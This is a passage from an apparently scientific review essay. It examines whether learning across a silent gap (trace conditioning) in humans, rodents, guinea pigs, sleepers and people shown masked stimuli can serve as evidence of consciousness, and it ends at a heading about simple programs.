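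The table does not show the clean split between two systems, however, because delay conditioning with two sounds also failed under the 2-back task. When Carter and colleagues analysed the two-sound groups together, they found that a gap and a harder task each reduced conditioning, but not that the harder task reduced trace conditioning more than delay conditioning. They point out that trace conditioning had already dropped to nothing at 1-back and could not fall further, which may have hidden such an effect. They summarise the results by saying that the more an experiment demands of a person, the less conditioning occurs. On that view, a gap and having to tell two sounds apart are two of several demands.

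The awareness scores also fit poorly with the idea that distraction works by keeping people ignorant. People with no task averaged 15.2 out of 17 on the questionnaire, and people with a task averaged 13.4. The drop was statistically significant, but 13.4 is still far above the 8.5 expected from guessing, so many of the distracted people must have known a good deal about which sound came with the shock. Among the 18 people who had trace conditioning with two sounds, those with higher awareness scores showed stronger conditioning (a correlation of 0.61), but only in the final phase, when the shocks had stopped. There was no significant correlation during the learning phase. Carter and colleagues also found no gambler's fallacy in the skin responses.

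They offered two explanations, which could both be true. Complex forms of conditioning may require explicit knowledge that a distracted person cannot acquire. Alternatively, a demanding task may suppress the amygdala, which fear conditioning depends on. The distraction would then act on fear directly, and awareness would have little to do with it. The individual "no" results are also weak, because with four or six people in a group, a modest amount of learning could easily have gone undetected.

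### A flashing light and the mouse brain

The mouse version, with Koch as a co-author, came out later the same year. In *Trace but not delay fear conditioning requires attention and the anterior cingulate*, Han, O'Tuathaigh and colleagues (2003) played mice a 16-second tone and then gave them a shock to the feet, six times in all. The shock came as soon as the tone ended for some mice and 18 seconds later for others. Mice can't do the 2-back task, so Han and colleagues used a white light as the distraction, flashing it for three seconds at irregular intervals. The next day, they played the tone in a different cage and measured how much of the time each mouse froze, a sign of fear.

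Mice trained with the flashing light froze less to the tone if there had been a gap between the tone and the shock. Without a gap, the light made no significant difference. To test whether the mice had learned to fear the light instead of the tone, Han and colleagues flashed the light on the test day. The mice did not freeze to it, whichever training they had had. A separate experiment with 24 mice confirmed that mice could learn to associate the light with shock. Those that had received the light paired with a shock froze 64% of the time when it flashed, compared with about 5% for those that had only received shocks. Han and colleagues concluded that the light had disrupted attention.

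Han and colleagues then looked at the anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain that is active in people during tasks that require attention. In one part of it, they counted about 50% more cells that had recently been active after trace conditioning than after delay conditioning, using four brains for each type. To test whether the area was necessary, they destroyed it with a toxin in other mice before training. These mice failed at trace conditioning but learned normally when there was no gap. Damage to the visual cortex had no such effect, so the cause was not brain damage in general.

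A more recent experiment casts doubt on how general this is. In *Muscimol-induced inactivation of the anterior cingulate cortex*, a study of 48 rats, Pezze, Marshall and Cassaday (2020) temporarily silenced the same area before conditioning with a 10-second gap. They expected this to impair trace conditioning, but it did not. The two experiments used different species, gaps and methods of switching off the area, so their results do not strictly contradict each other.

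In both Caltech studies, adding a gap also lengthened the time from the start of the tone to the shock. It rose from 16 to 34 seconds in Han and colleagues' experiment and from 0.75 to 4 seconds in Carter and colleagues'. The longer wait might therefore explain some of the fragility that looks like an effect of the gap. Lovibond and colleagues avoided this problem in their eyeblink study by keeping the total time the same in both procedures.

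Han and colleagues wrote that they had not proved that the anterior cingulate is required for attention, and that the damage might have interfered with something else. They cited the human eyeblink findings on awareness and suggested that their mice might help researchers study how awareness relates to attention. A flashing light made the mice lose track of the tone, which shows that they need attention, or at least an undisturbed interval, to keep track of it. But the mice could not report what they knew, so it remains open whether they normally know that the tone predicts the shock in the sense that a volunteer knows it.

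### What the unaware volunteers lacked

Clark and Squire found that people who could report which sound predicted the puff learned to blink across a gap of up to a second, and people who could not report it did not learn. The later experiments give some support for a causal link, since explaining the rule improved learning and distraction impaired it. All of these results concern knowledge of which sound predicted the puff, but Crick and Koch needed the much broader claim that memory across a gap requires consciousness.

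Everyone in these experiments was conscious, including the volunteers who failed. They were watching a film and could presumably hear the sounds. The experiments therefore don't measure how often an unconscious system would learn across a gap, and we need that rate to judge how strongly passing the test suggests consciousness.

The unaware volunteers had not worked out a rule that others pieced together over dozens of trials, but they did not obviously lack short-term memory. If the experimenter had stopped the film one second after a sound and asked whether it was the tone or the noise, most could surely have answered. Clark and Squire's explanation is about learning the rule slowly over many trials, whereas Crick and Koch's argument is about holding a single stimulus in memory for a few seconds.

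## Has the human evidence held up?

Trace conditioning can test for awareness only if people must know the rule to learn across a gap, but can learn without knowing it in delay conditioning, where there is no gap. Clark and Squire reported both results in 1998. Other laboratories have mostly confirmed the first, but several have failed to find delay conditioning in people who don't know the rule.

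### Experiments with two sounds

Knuttinen and colleagues suspected that age might explain the original pattern. Clark and Squire had matched their volunteers to amnesic patients, so the volunteers were about 67 on average. Older people condition less well than young ones. The new experiment compared 69 people aged 20 to 35 with 65 people aged 60 to 75, divided among two delay and two trace procedures.

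Age affected how well people learned across a gap, but awareness mattered in both age groups and in all four procedures. In the delay groups, aware participants blinked at the CS+ at least 50 percentage points more often than at the CS−, while the difference for unaware participants never exceeded 10 points. Everyone who learned to tell the sounds apart in the delay procedures was classified as aware. With a one-second gap, the difference reached about 40 points in aware young people and about 25 in aware older people, but stayed at zero in unaware people.

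This is stronger evidence about delay conditioning than the 1998 result. Fewer than half of the older people in each group were aware, so the two delay groups included at least 18 unaware older people, compared with three or seven unaware volunteers in Clark and Squire's delay groups. The questionnaire also clearly separated aware participants, who answered about 15 of the 17 questions correctly, from unaware ones, who answered no more than 10. Knuttinen and colleagues used a slightly softer tone than Clark and Squire and began with some unpaired sounds and puffs. To check whether these differences mattered, they trained six more older people exactly as Clark and Squire had, and got the same result.

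Peter Lovibond's group in Sydney then ran two experiments with the procedure from Squire's laboratory. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports that only people who knew the rule learned, whether or not there was a gap.

Squire's group stood by its finding in *Acquisition of Differential Delay Eyeblink Classical Conditioning Is Independent of Awareness* (Smith, Clark and colleagues, 2005), which reported four experiments with older and younger participants, using two pure tones as well as a tone and noise. The group explained the Northwestern result by arguing that Knuttinen and colleagues had counted blinks that came too early. Squire's group discards any blink that begins more than 500 ms before the puff because it may be deliberate, and counting deliberate blinks could create a link between awareness and "conditioning". However,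 Lovibond's group used the same 500 ms window in its later studies and still found the link, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

The best independent support for Squire's group comes from Auburn University. *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* describes 60 students in three groups of 20, all trained without a gap. The first group heard a 1,000 Hz tone and white noise, and both aware and unaware students showed learning from the second of five blocks onwards. The second group heard tones of 1,000 and 1,400 Hz, and the aware students learned earlier than the unaware ones. The third group heard tones of 1,000 and 1,150 Hz, and nobody learned, although 15 of the 20 knew which tone came with the puff.

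The third group shows that awareness is not enough for conditioning. The first two may show that it is unnecessary, but that depends on how little the "unaware" students knew. To count as aware, a student had to answer at least 12 of 14 true-or-false questions correctly and also mark the right moment for the puff on a diagram. A student with 11 correct answers and a correct diagram counted as unaware but probably knew the rule or most of it, since guessing produces a score of 11 or more only about 3% of the time.

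### One sound instead of two

Squire's group also narrowed its claim. In 2002, as Lovibond and colleagues recount, it suggested that telling two signals apart may sometimes need declarative memory even when there is no gap. Delay conditioning with a single tone would then be the purer case of unconscious learning. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the evidence from Clark and Squire's original demonstration, which used two sounds.

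The group already had some evidence about single tones from its 2001 study of 40 people, in which knowledge measured after just ten trials predicted later learning only when there was a gap between the tone and the puff. Another laboratory had reported in 1997 that awareness was unrelated to single-tone delay conditioning. Single-tone studies are difficult because almost everyone quickly notices that the tone comes before the puff, which leaves few unaware people to study.

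In a 2013 experiment, Lovibond and colleagues disguised the rule linking the tone to the air puff. They told 166 students that the study was about hearing. On each trial with a tone, the students heard a series of spoken letters at different volumes and then said which letter matched the tone in loudness. The experimenters gave a false reason for the air puffs, and mixed 50 pairings of tone and puff with 25 puffs alone and 25 trials with neither. Afterwards, the students answered five questions about the rule. About two-thirds got four or five right and were counted as aware.

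Aware students showed more conditioning than unaware ones (p ≈ 0.01), and this relationship did not differ detectably between delay and trace conditioning. The 52 unaware students still blinked slightly more when there was a tone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Lovibond and colleagues suspected that some of them had partly understood the rule, so they repeated the analysis with only the 37 who had at most two correct answers. In this group, the difference was smaller and not close to significant.

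They also asked the students to press a button whenever they expected a puff, and used the presses to estimate when 79 of the students understood the pattern. The extra blinking at the tone was much stronger after that point. It was slightly present before then (p = 0.049), but the button presses showed a similar early trend, so the estimates may have been a few trials too late.

This study is much larger than the one it answers, and it is strong evidence that awareness and single-tone conditioning go together. It does not show that unaware people learn nothing. Lovibond and colleagues claim that the remaining difference among the 37 students would not approach significance even with greater statistical power. That claim is wrong as stated, because the same difference would be significant in about 150 such students.

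### Telling people the rule

A correlation between knowledge and blinking does not show that knowledge contributes to the blinking, because two separate systems could learn the same rule from the same events at about the same rate. Manns, Clark and Squire (2000), in *Parallel Acquisition of Awareness and Trace Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, found that knowledge and blinking developed together when there was a gap. Weidemann and Antees (2012), in *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning*, applied a similar button-press method to delay conditioning and found the same. Their result removes a contrast between the two procedures but does not show whether knowledge causes the blinking.

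So Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (*I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, 2016) changed what people knew while keeping their task the same. They first taught 80 students two tasks. In one, the students pressed a button for a tone and did nothing for an air puff. In the other, they watched coloured shapes and pressed a different button when a shape repeated. The experimenters then combined the tasks, so that a shape appeared and a tone or a puff followed 1,250 ms later while the shape was still on the screen. For three of the four groups, one particular shape always came before the puff.

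| Group (20 students each) | What the students heard about the rule | Number aware afterwards | Extra blinks at the shape that came before the puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Which shape came before the puff | 20 | From the first block of trials |
| Relational | That the tasks were connected, but not how | 16 | Developed gradually |
| Uninformed | Nothing | 9 | No more than in the random group |
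| Random | Nothing, and there was no rule | – | – |

Students in the uninformed group had to attend to the shapes and the puffs, and they experienced the crucial pairing 60 times. An automatic system that links whatever events occur together should have learned it. Among students in the relational and uninformed groups, Weidemann and colleagues found no reliable learning in the 15 who remained unaware, while the 25 who became aware reached the same level as the informed group. Because the design does not rely on distraction, inattention to the signals cannot explain the result.

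The result shows that telling people a rule can cause anticipatory blinking when there is no gap. It is weaker evidence about people who don't know the rule. There were only 15 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for their learning (−0.16 to 0.41 in standardised units) overlaps with the interval for the aware students (0.20 to 0.63). The trials also came every 2.65 seconds, compared with 10 to 15 seconds in the usual eyeblink experiment, and close spacing generally slows conditioning. A defender of Squire's view could dispute Weidemann and colleagues' claim that the conditions were "nearly ideal" for automatic learning.

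The informed students blinked at the right shape almost immediately, which looks more like acting on advice than like slow conditioning. Weidemann and colleagues excluded large, early, sustained blinks as probably voluntary, but no filter of this kind is reliable. The 2023 study *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* mentions earlier work in which people produced blinks that looked conditioned when asked to. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) calls the role of volition an unsolved issue. Voluntary blinks could explain why aware people score higher, but not why unaware people score near zero in delay conditioning, where Squire's account says they should learn anyway.

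### The Perruchet effect

The gambler's-fallacy experiment from Squire's group followed a design that the French psychologist Pierre Perruchet published in 1985. After a run of puffs, people in delay conditioning expect another puff less strongly but blink more. Researchers call this the Perruchet effect. Because conscious expectation and blinking move in opposite directions, the effect is probably the best human evidence for learning that is separate from conscious knowledge. However, everyone in such an experiment knows that puffs sometimes follow the tone, so the effect does not involve unaware participants.

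The objection is that a recent puff in the eye may leave a person readier to blink at anything, so the changes in blinking may have nothing to do with learning about the tone. If trials come every 12 seconds, a person who has just had a puff hears the next tone 12 seconds later, while a person who has had three tones alone hears it 48 seconds after the last puff. The first person might blink more just because the puff was more recent. Weidemann and colleagues note that the effect supports two learning systems only if the changes come from associative learning, and that researchers dispute whether they do. A fair test would vary how recently the puffs came without pairing them with tones.

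This objection alone does not fully explain the results from Squire's group. A recent puff should also make people in trace conditioning jumpy, but they blinked most when they most expected a puff. Expectation may have had a stronger influence in trace conditioning and hidden the effect of recent puffs, but the difference between the procedures would still need explaining.

### How a noisy questionnaire creates unaware learners

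Much of the dispute depends on a few questions that participants answer after the experiment. They may have known the rule during the session and forgotten it, or misread a question. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, show how much the number of people counted as unaware can depend on the cut-off. In one fear-conditioning study, 8 of 10 people counted as unaware under the original cut-off, but only 4 would have under a more lenient definition of awareness.

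Classification errors can also make learning appear where there is none. Suppose that nobody can learn without knowing the rule, so that people who know it blink 40 percentage points more often at the CS+ than at the CS−, and everyone else shows no difference. Suppose too that the questionnaire classes a fifth of those who know the rule as unaware, and a tenth of the others as aware. For 100 people, the results would be as follows.

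| | 50 people know the rule | 80 people know the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who know it but count as unaware | 10 | 16 |
| People who don't know it and count as unaware | 45 | 18 |
| Average differential score of the "unaware" group | 7 points | 19 points |

In both cases, the "unaware" group seems to have learned, although no unaware person has. The false effect is larger when the rule is easy, because more of the group's members are aware people misclassified as unaware. This is a form of regression to the mean, in which people chosen for an extreme score on one imperfect measure tend to score less extremely on another. One remedy is to add a second, independent test of awareness and count only people who fail both as unaware. The Auburn group used two tests but counted students as unaware if they failed either, which makes this kind of error more likely.

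The order of the trials may also produce false learning. Experimenters, including Knuttinen and colleagues, usually avoid presenting the same signal more than twice in a row. If the order is otherwise random, the next sound differs from the last one about two-thirds of the time. Someone who senses this pattern can expect a puff at the right moments without knowing which sound predicts it. Mertens and Engelhard cite several fear-conditioning studies in which trial order could account for learning that appeared to occur without awareness.

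These problems weaken the evidence that unaware people learn in delay conditioning, but they don't easily explain the difference Clark and Squire found between delay and trace conditioning. Misclassified people and predictable trials should also have produced some apparent learning in the unaware trace group, which showed none. However, the groups had seven people or fewer, so chance could account for the difference.

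Noise can also hide learning without awareness, since a small effect is easy to miss in a group of 15. And some people may still learn the rule by noticing their own blinks. This problem doesn't affect the informed group in the 2016 experiment, because the experimenters told them the rule before the blinking began.

### Does the gap matter?

The review by Mertens and Engelhard covers 41 studies of conditioned fear in which the experimenters tried to hide the rule. Studies with better methods were less likely to report learning without awareness, and there were signs that journals had favored positive results. They found no convincing evidence of fear conditioning without awareness, and no conditions in which it reliably appears. One of the 41, a 2006 study by Knight and colleagues with only 26 participants, did find the contrast that the consciousness test depends on. Knight and colleagues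 adjusted the loudness of tones so that people sometimes failed to hear them, and the unheard tones produced conditioned skin responses in delay conditioning but not in trace conditioning.

The review excluded eyeblink studies, so it cannot settle the argument between the San Diego and Sydney researchers. Eyeblink conditioning may also differ from fear conditioning because it depends so heavily on the cerebellum. A more recent study, *Fast implicit and slow explicit learning of temporal context* (2025), approached the question through timing. People learned to time a button press from a visual cue while also learning to blink before an air puff. The blinks were almost always timed more precisely than the presses, and for most people the two timings were not systematically related. This suggests that blinks and presses are timed separately. But the participants were deliberately trying to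 learn the intervals, so the study doesn't show that people can learn to blink according to a rule they don't know.

Clark and Squire's amnesic patients learned two-sound delay conditioning normally, which is still hard for Lovibond's side to explain unless the patients knew the rule during the session and then forgot it. Knuttinen and colleagues also cite a later study in which people with moderate amnesia could tell the two sounds apart, but people with severe amnesia, who also did poorly on tests of attention, could not.

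For healthy people, however, the balance of evidence is against a clean contrast between learning with a gap and learning without one. Laboratories broadly agree that learning across a gap goes with awareness. They get different results on whether people can learn without awareness when there is no gap, but the largest studies mostly suggest that people can't, or that they learn very little. In an experiment from 2000 that Knuttinen and colleagues describe, watching a silent film or doing a verbal task disrupted delay conditioning with two tones, but not conditioning with a single signal, whether or not there was a gap. Learning was fragile in that experiment because people had to tell two signals apart, not because they had to bridge a gap.

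If delay conditioning also depends on awareness, the silent second in trace conditioning adds nothing to the test. An animal that learned to blink at a tone still sounding when the puff arrived would give as much evidence of awareness as one that learned across a gap. The test would also lose its link to Crick and Koch's argument. They cared about the gap because it places a demand on short-term memory, but people would need to be aware that one event predicts another whether or not there was a gap between them.

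Lovibond and colleagues suggest that conditioning may depend on awareness in intact animals too. But their evidence comes only from human adults, who look for rules and can act on them, and the suggestion is hard to reconcile with reports of conditioning in sleeping people and in animals without a cortex. Adults may usually learn these tasks by working out the rule, even if a simpler nervous system can learn them another way.

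## Can a gap be bridged without consciousness?

Everyone in the human conditioning experiments described so far was conscious, so the results don't show how often an unconscious system could bridge a gap. Some neuroscientists have recorded from the brain during the gap to find out what carries the signal across. Others have looked for learning or memory across a gap in animals with the forebrain disconnected, in sleeping people, and in people who did not notice the signal.

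### What carries a tone across the silence?

Neuroscientists have considered three main ways the brain could keep a trace of a tone after it stops. The neurons that respond to the tone might keep one another firing until the puff arrives. The tone might instead start a chain of cells that fire one after another, so that the cell active at any moment also indicates how much time has passed. Or the tone might briefly change the strength of certain synapses, leaving a trace that requires no firing until something reactivates it.

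In Crick and Koch's theory, a person is conscious of what the winning group of neurons represents while that group stays active. Neurons that keep firing through the gap could therefore be part of a conscious memory of the tone. An animal that relied instead on a change in its synapses, without continued firing, would bridge the gap unconsciously, even if it had consciously heard the tone.

In *Hippocampal Network Reorganization Underlies the Formation of a Temporal Association Memory*, Ahmed, Priestley and colleagues (2020) looked for the first two mechanisms in the hippocampus of six mice. They held each thirsty mouse still under a microscope, with water available to lick. The mouse heard one of two sounds for 20 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of silence. After one of the sounds, the silence ended with a puff of air to the snout. Within six pairings, the mice learned to lick less when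 they heard that sound. When the experimenters suppressed activity in CA1, a part of the hippocampus, the mice learned less well.

The microscope recorded 1,991 neurons in CA1. To look for a chain of activity, Ahmed and colleagues trained a computer program to estimate from the neurons' activity how much of the trial had passed, but it did no better than chance. They also searched for chains that started at varying moments and found none. To look for sustained firing, they trained other programs to identify, second by second, which sound the mouse had heard. These programs did poorly until the puff arrived. The researchers could reliably identify the sound only when they averaged the neurons' activity over many seconds, and only after the mice had learned. Some information about the sound therefore persisted during the silence, but in sparse and irregular firing.

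Ahmed and colleagues suggest that synapses store the information. Existing theories explain such storage for only about a second, and the gap in this experiment was 15 seconds, so they speculate about how it could last longer. They also note that most earlier reports of chains came from animals that were running or free to move, whereas these mice could not move. The study covers only one part of the brain, so the tone might have kept neurons firing elsewhere. One candidate is the prefrontal cortex, where researchers have been able to tell from recordings in monkeys which signal was given, during a gap about a tenth as long. The results therefore count against two popular accounts of what the hippocampus does, but they don't show that the mice bridged the gap without sustained firing anywhere in the brain.

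Much of the hippocampus's contribution to learning across a gap may come after the gap. In *The hippocampus contributes to retroactive stimulus associations during trace fear conditioning*, Puhger, Crestani and colleagues (2024) found that activity in CA1 rose for a sustained period after a foot shock but not after the tone that preceded it. When they silenced CA1 immediately after the shock, the animals later remembered the association less well. They propose that the shock reactivates a dormant trace of the tone and that the hippocampus then links the two. If so, the animal would not need to keep the tone in mind during the gap, although Koch's argument assumes that it must. But recalling the tone after the shock could itself be conscious, as when a person hears a crash and only then recalls the squeal of brakes.

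### Gap, timing or difficulty?

Clark and Squire thought that trace conditioning needs the hippocampus because this kind of learning needs conscious knowledge. Other researchers have proposed that the hippocampus connects events separated in time, that it times responses when the interval before the puff or shock is awkwardly long, or that any sufficiently difficult task engages it. None of these explanations obviously requires consciousness.

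Rats usually need many more trials to learn across a gap than without one (delay conditioning), so an ordinary comparison of the two procedures can't separate the effect of the gap from the effect of difficulty. Beylin, Gandhi and colleagues tried to separate them in *The Role of the Hippocampus in Trace Conditioning* (2001) by making delay conditioning harder. They destroyed the hippocampus in some rats and gave others sham surgery, then trained them to blink at a burst of noise that came before a shock near the eye. In the "long delay" task, the noise started much earlier than in ordinary delay conditioning and continued until the shock. Healthy rats learned this task about as slowly as they learned across a gap.

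| Task | From start of noise to shock | Silent gap | Rats without a hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 750 ms | None | Learned normally |
| Trace | 750 ms | 500 ms | Severe and lasting impairment |
| Long delay | 1,400 ms | None | Learned slowly, but many succeeded by 1,200 trials |

Rats without a hippocampus thus had trouble with a task with no gap, but they coped with the gap if they had already learned one of the delay tasks. The hippocampus therefore seems to matter more for learning the association than for bridging the silence on each trial. However, Beylin and colleagues counted any blink that began within 500 ms of the shock. A rat could meet that standard in the trace task by blinking just as the noise stopped, which requires almost no bridging.

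The experiment doesn't fully separate difficulty from timing, because the researchers made the task harder by lengthening the interval. Work with guinea pigs suggests that difficulty matters, since they need the hippocampus for delay conditioning with a soft tone but not with a loud one. The gap itself probably matters too. In Beylin and colleagues' study, the impairment was worse with a gap than in the long-delay task, and researchers studying fear in rats later attributed the need for the hippocampus to the gap between the end of the signal and the shock.

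So an animal might need the hippocampus for trace conditioning simply because the task is hard, whether or not it consciously knows the rule.

### Guinea pigs with the forebrain disconnected

The most direct way to test whether the forebrain is needed to bridge the gap is to disconnect the forebrain. In *Trace eyeblink conditioning in decerebrate guinea pigs*, Kotani, Kawahara and Kirino (2003) studied animals that, after surgery, had to do the task with the cerebellum and brainstem but without the forebrain, which includes the hippocampus and the cortex. The animals heard a 350 ms tone and then received a shock near the eye, either immediately or after a gap of 100, 250 or 500 ms.

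The animals learned readily with no gap or a gap of 100 ms. With a gap of 500 ms, they still learned to blink at suitable times, but they needed many more trials and responded erratically. They learned easily across 500 ms if the experimenters lengthened the gap in steps, although they blinked less often after the step from 250 to 500 ms. The step from 100 to 250 ms caused no such drop. Kotani and colleagues concluded that the cerebellum and brainstem can maintain a trace of the tone for half a second, and that the forebrain may make the learning faster and more stable.

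This result matters because 500 ms is within the range used in human eyeblink studies, and because intact animals of every species examined had needed the hippocampus for a gap of that length. If animals without a working forebrain are unconscious, an unconscious system can pass a short version of the trace test. Crick and Koch's theory implies that these animals are unconscious, since it describes conscious content as activity in the cortex and connected structures. A minority of theorists think the upper brainstem can support consciousness, so they need not accept this conclusion.

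A defender of the test could reply that intact animals solve the task differently. Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice*, found that even with a gap of 250 ms, learning in intact mice depends on the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala as well as the cerebellum. A blink in an intact animal may therefore reflect forebrain processes that the disconnected guinea pigs lacked. This weakens the comparison between the two, but anyone using the test would need to show how the animal solved the task, and the blink alone does not show that. How quickly and steadily the animal learns might help, though a slow learner could equally be a conscious animal with a poor memory.

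### Tones and smells during sleep

Sleeping people are a more relevant comparison, because the claim that Crick and Koch started from is about humans. In 2012, researchers in Israel reported that sleeping people can learn to link a tone to a smell that arrives an average of 2.7 seconds after the tone ends. People sniff more strongly at pleasant smells than at unpleasant ones, even in their sleep, and the experiment relied on this. One tone, lasting a second, came before the smell of shampoo or deodorant, and another came before the smell of rotten fish or carrion. On a third of trials, the tone came alone, so that the researchers could see whether the sleeper had begun to sniff differently at the tone.

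To rule out learning during brief awakenings, the researchers analysed 20 sleepers whose recordings showed no sign of arousal around any of the first 18 pairings, and discarded all data after a sleeper's first arousal. These sleepers sniffed at 102% of their usual volume after the tone that had predicted a pleasant smell and at 94% after the other tone. The difference was statistically significant and appeared within a few trials. A second experiment found learning in both dreaming (REM) and non-REM sleep.

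The next morning, six people who had slept undisturbed through every pairing still sniffed more when they heard the "pleasant" tone, though none of them knew about any sounds or smells in the night. This part of the evidence is thin because it comes from only six people. An analysis of all 28 sleepers from the first experiment gave the same result, but some of them had stirred during the pairings.

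If learning across a gap required reportable knowledge of the rule, these sleepers should have learned nothing. But they could have been conscious of the tone at night even though they knew nothing in the morning. Scott, Samaha and colleagues, in *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations*, point out that people can have conscious experiences in both REM and non-REM sleep. A sleeper might have heard the tone in a dream, expected a bad smell and forgotten everything by morning. The Israeli researchers themselves acknowledged that a small region of the brain might have been awake without showing up in the recordings.

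It is plausible that dreamers noticed the rule while asleep and later forgot it, but this is difficult to test, and even waking people often miss the rule while watching a film. It seems more likely that sleepers can learn a link between a sound and a smell without working out a rule. Smell may be a special case, though, because its signals, unlike those for hearing and sight, reach the cortex without first passing through the thalamus, and because a few pairings with a strong smell are enough for learning. Even if sleepers can learn this link, they may not be able to learn to blink before an air puff.

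### Signals that people do not notice

An experimenter can also hide the signal from someone who is awake, rather than change the person's state of consciousness. In a typical study, a picture appears for a few hundredths of a second and another immediately covers it, so the person reports seeing only the second. Bekinschtein and colleagues review experiments in which such masked pictures came before electric shocks and later produced a skin response. This worked with pictures of snakes, spiders and angry faces, but not with pictures unrelated to fear.

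Critics have two explanations that do not involve unconscious learning. The participants may have glimpsed enough of the pictures to tell them apart, or the shocks may have made them more reactive to frightening pictures in general, so that no association was necessary. Experiments with neutral material have produced confusing results. Bekinschtein and colleagues describe a 2004 study with masked words in which four of the eight people who could not detect the words learned, compared with two of the 18 who could. When the researchers instead asked whether people could identify the words, one of the ten who could not had learned, compared with seven of the 12 who could. Bekinschtein and colleagues conclude that emotional pictures can produce trace conditioning without awareness, but that the evidence for neutral stimuli is inconclusive.

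Scott and colleagues used neutral material and hid both items in each pair. In their first experiment, they played 60 volunteers a man's name followed by a profession, so quietly that the volunteers said they could not make out the words. One name was paired with a creative profession and another with an uncreative one. The volunteers then heard a name clearly and had to classify one of the professions as quickly as possible. They were slower when the name had been paired with that profession. The researchers found the same effect with written words, with spoken names and written professions, and, in a fifth experiment, with stimuli that were not words.

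These results challenge theories on which information has to be conscious before the brain can combine it across the senses. They are much weaker evidence about gaps, because only 10 ms separated one word from the next in the streams of words that Scott and colleagues used to set the volume. The evidence also depends on what people said about their own hearing. Scott and colleagues lowered the volume until a person failed to notice the target word six times in a row, but a cautious listener may say "no" while still catching a little of the sound. They answer that the theory they are testing defines a conscious stimulus as one that a person can report. That is a good reply for their purpose, but someone who thinks that people can have faint experiences without reporting them has no reason to accept it.

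In a small but more relevant study by Knight and colleagues, unheard tones produced conditioning only when there was no gap. This suggests that even if people can associate signals they don't notice, a silent interval may prevent them from doing so.

### Remembering the position of an unseen target

The closest human counterpart to Koch's delay test involves no conditioning. A target appears briefly, and the person has to use what appeared after a delay. Soto, Mäntylä and Silvanto reported in 2011 that people could do better than chance on such a task even when they said they had not seen the target. *Integrating Consciousness Science with Cognitive Neuroscience* cites their work in discussing whether working memory is always conscious.

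*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* describes an experiment in which 21 people tried to remember where a masked target had flashed. After zero or four seconds, they pointed out the position and then rated how visible the target had been. They were right on 78% of the trials when they had seen the target and 26% when they said they had not, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Performance on the unseen trials held up across the four-second wait and when people also had to remember five digits. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea, suggested by the case of the woman posting a letter, that unconscious visual information disappears at once.

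Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) made the task harder in *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*. They flashed stimuli at two positions, one after the other, and asked 38 people to report both positions in order 2.5 seconds later. They concluded that people can retain both the positions and their order without being aware of them.

The simplest objection is that people sometimes see the target faintly and say that they didn't. The numbers from the 21-person experiment show how often this would have to happen. Suppose that people are right 78% of the time whenever they see the target, whatever they say afterwards, and otherwise guess:

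share of "unseen" trials actually seen × 78% + remaining share × 5% = 26%

The result would not require any unconscious memory if people were wrong about their own experience on about 28% of the "unseen" trials. Faint glimpses would presumably help less than clear ones, so the share would have to be higher. That is a lot of error, but people might well use the lowest rating to mean "hardly anything" instead of "nothing".

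The researchers checked whether people who were better at detecting the target also did better on the unseen trials, as this objection would suggest. They found no significant correlation, but with about 20 people, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.44 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate one.

Early guessing is another possible explanation. A person who has seen nothing may still have a hunch about the position, choose it immediately and consciously remember the choice for four seconds. Only the perception would then be unconscious. The experimenters added the digits partly to test whether people use conscious memory to retain the positions of unseen targets. But increasing the number of digits from one to five only reduced correct recall of them from 93% to 90%, so people probably had enough capacity left to remember one position as well.

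Persuh, LaRock and Berger (2018), in *Working Memory and Consciousness*, reviewed the visual experiments and concluded that they do not support an unconscious working-memory store. However, they think working memory may operate on unconsciously perceived information, as the early-guess explanation requires. Researchers still disagree. *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, published in 2025, treats it as established that people can briefly store unconsciously presented information, and examines what else they can do with it.

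One study found that people can't use unseen information very flexibly. The unseen stimuli activated the prefrontal cortex, but when a cue pointed to the wrong place, people did not shift their attention to the right one. *Nonconscious information can be identified as task-relevant but not prioritized* reports a similar limitation. The experimenters showed people two competing pictures while a flickering pattern hid them from awareness, and a cue indicated which one mattered. People later matched the relevant picture better than chance, but only if they had consciously seen the cue. Brain scans suggested that people retained only the relevant picture when they could see the pictures, but retained both when the pictures were hidden.

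This limitation leaves some support for Koch's argument, because unconscious storage seems to lack some of the control that working memory provides. But his test does not check whether the organism ignored a distractor or changed its plan, so storage alone might be enough to pass.

### Which gaps have people bridged without awareness?

In people, the sleep experiment is the best evidence that contingency awareness isn't needed to bridge a gap, in this case one of just under three seconds. The memory experiments are the best evidence that people can retain a stimulus they weren't aware of, for up to four seconds. Both durations are long enough to matter for Koch's test and longer than the usual gap in eyeblink conditioning. Neither line of evidence shows that a person with no experiences at all could bridge the gap, because sleepers may dream and the people in the memory experiments were awake.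 The guinea pigs come closer to that condition, but their gap was only half a second and they are a different species.

No human case conclusively shows that a gap can be bridged without consciousness, but the evidence makes it hard to defend the strict claim that it never can be. If people do store unseen positions for four seconds, an experimenter who looks only for performance above chance would count them as passing. How far they score above chance is more informative. In the 21-person experiment, people chose the correct position 78% of the time when they had seen the target and 26% of the time when they said they had not. By Bayes' rule, one correct answer would therefore roughly triple the odds that a person had seen the target. That is useful evidence, but it concerns people whose ability to see is not in question, and an experimenter testing a fly would have no corresponding figures.

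## Could a simple program pass the test?

Nobody knows how often an unconscious fly would pass a delay test, because nobody knows which flies, if any, are unconscious. A very small computer program is easier to judge, because its author knows everything it does and few people would think that a dozen numbers in a table have experiences. If such a program can learn across a silent gap, or hold back a choice for five seconds, then passing the test does not require consciousness.

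### A program that learns across a gap

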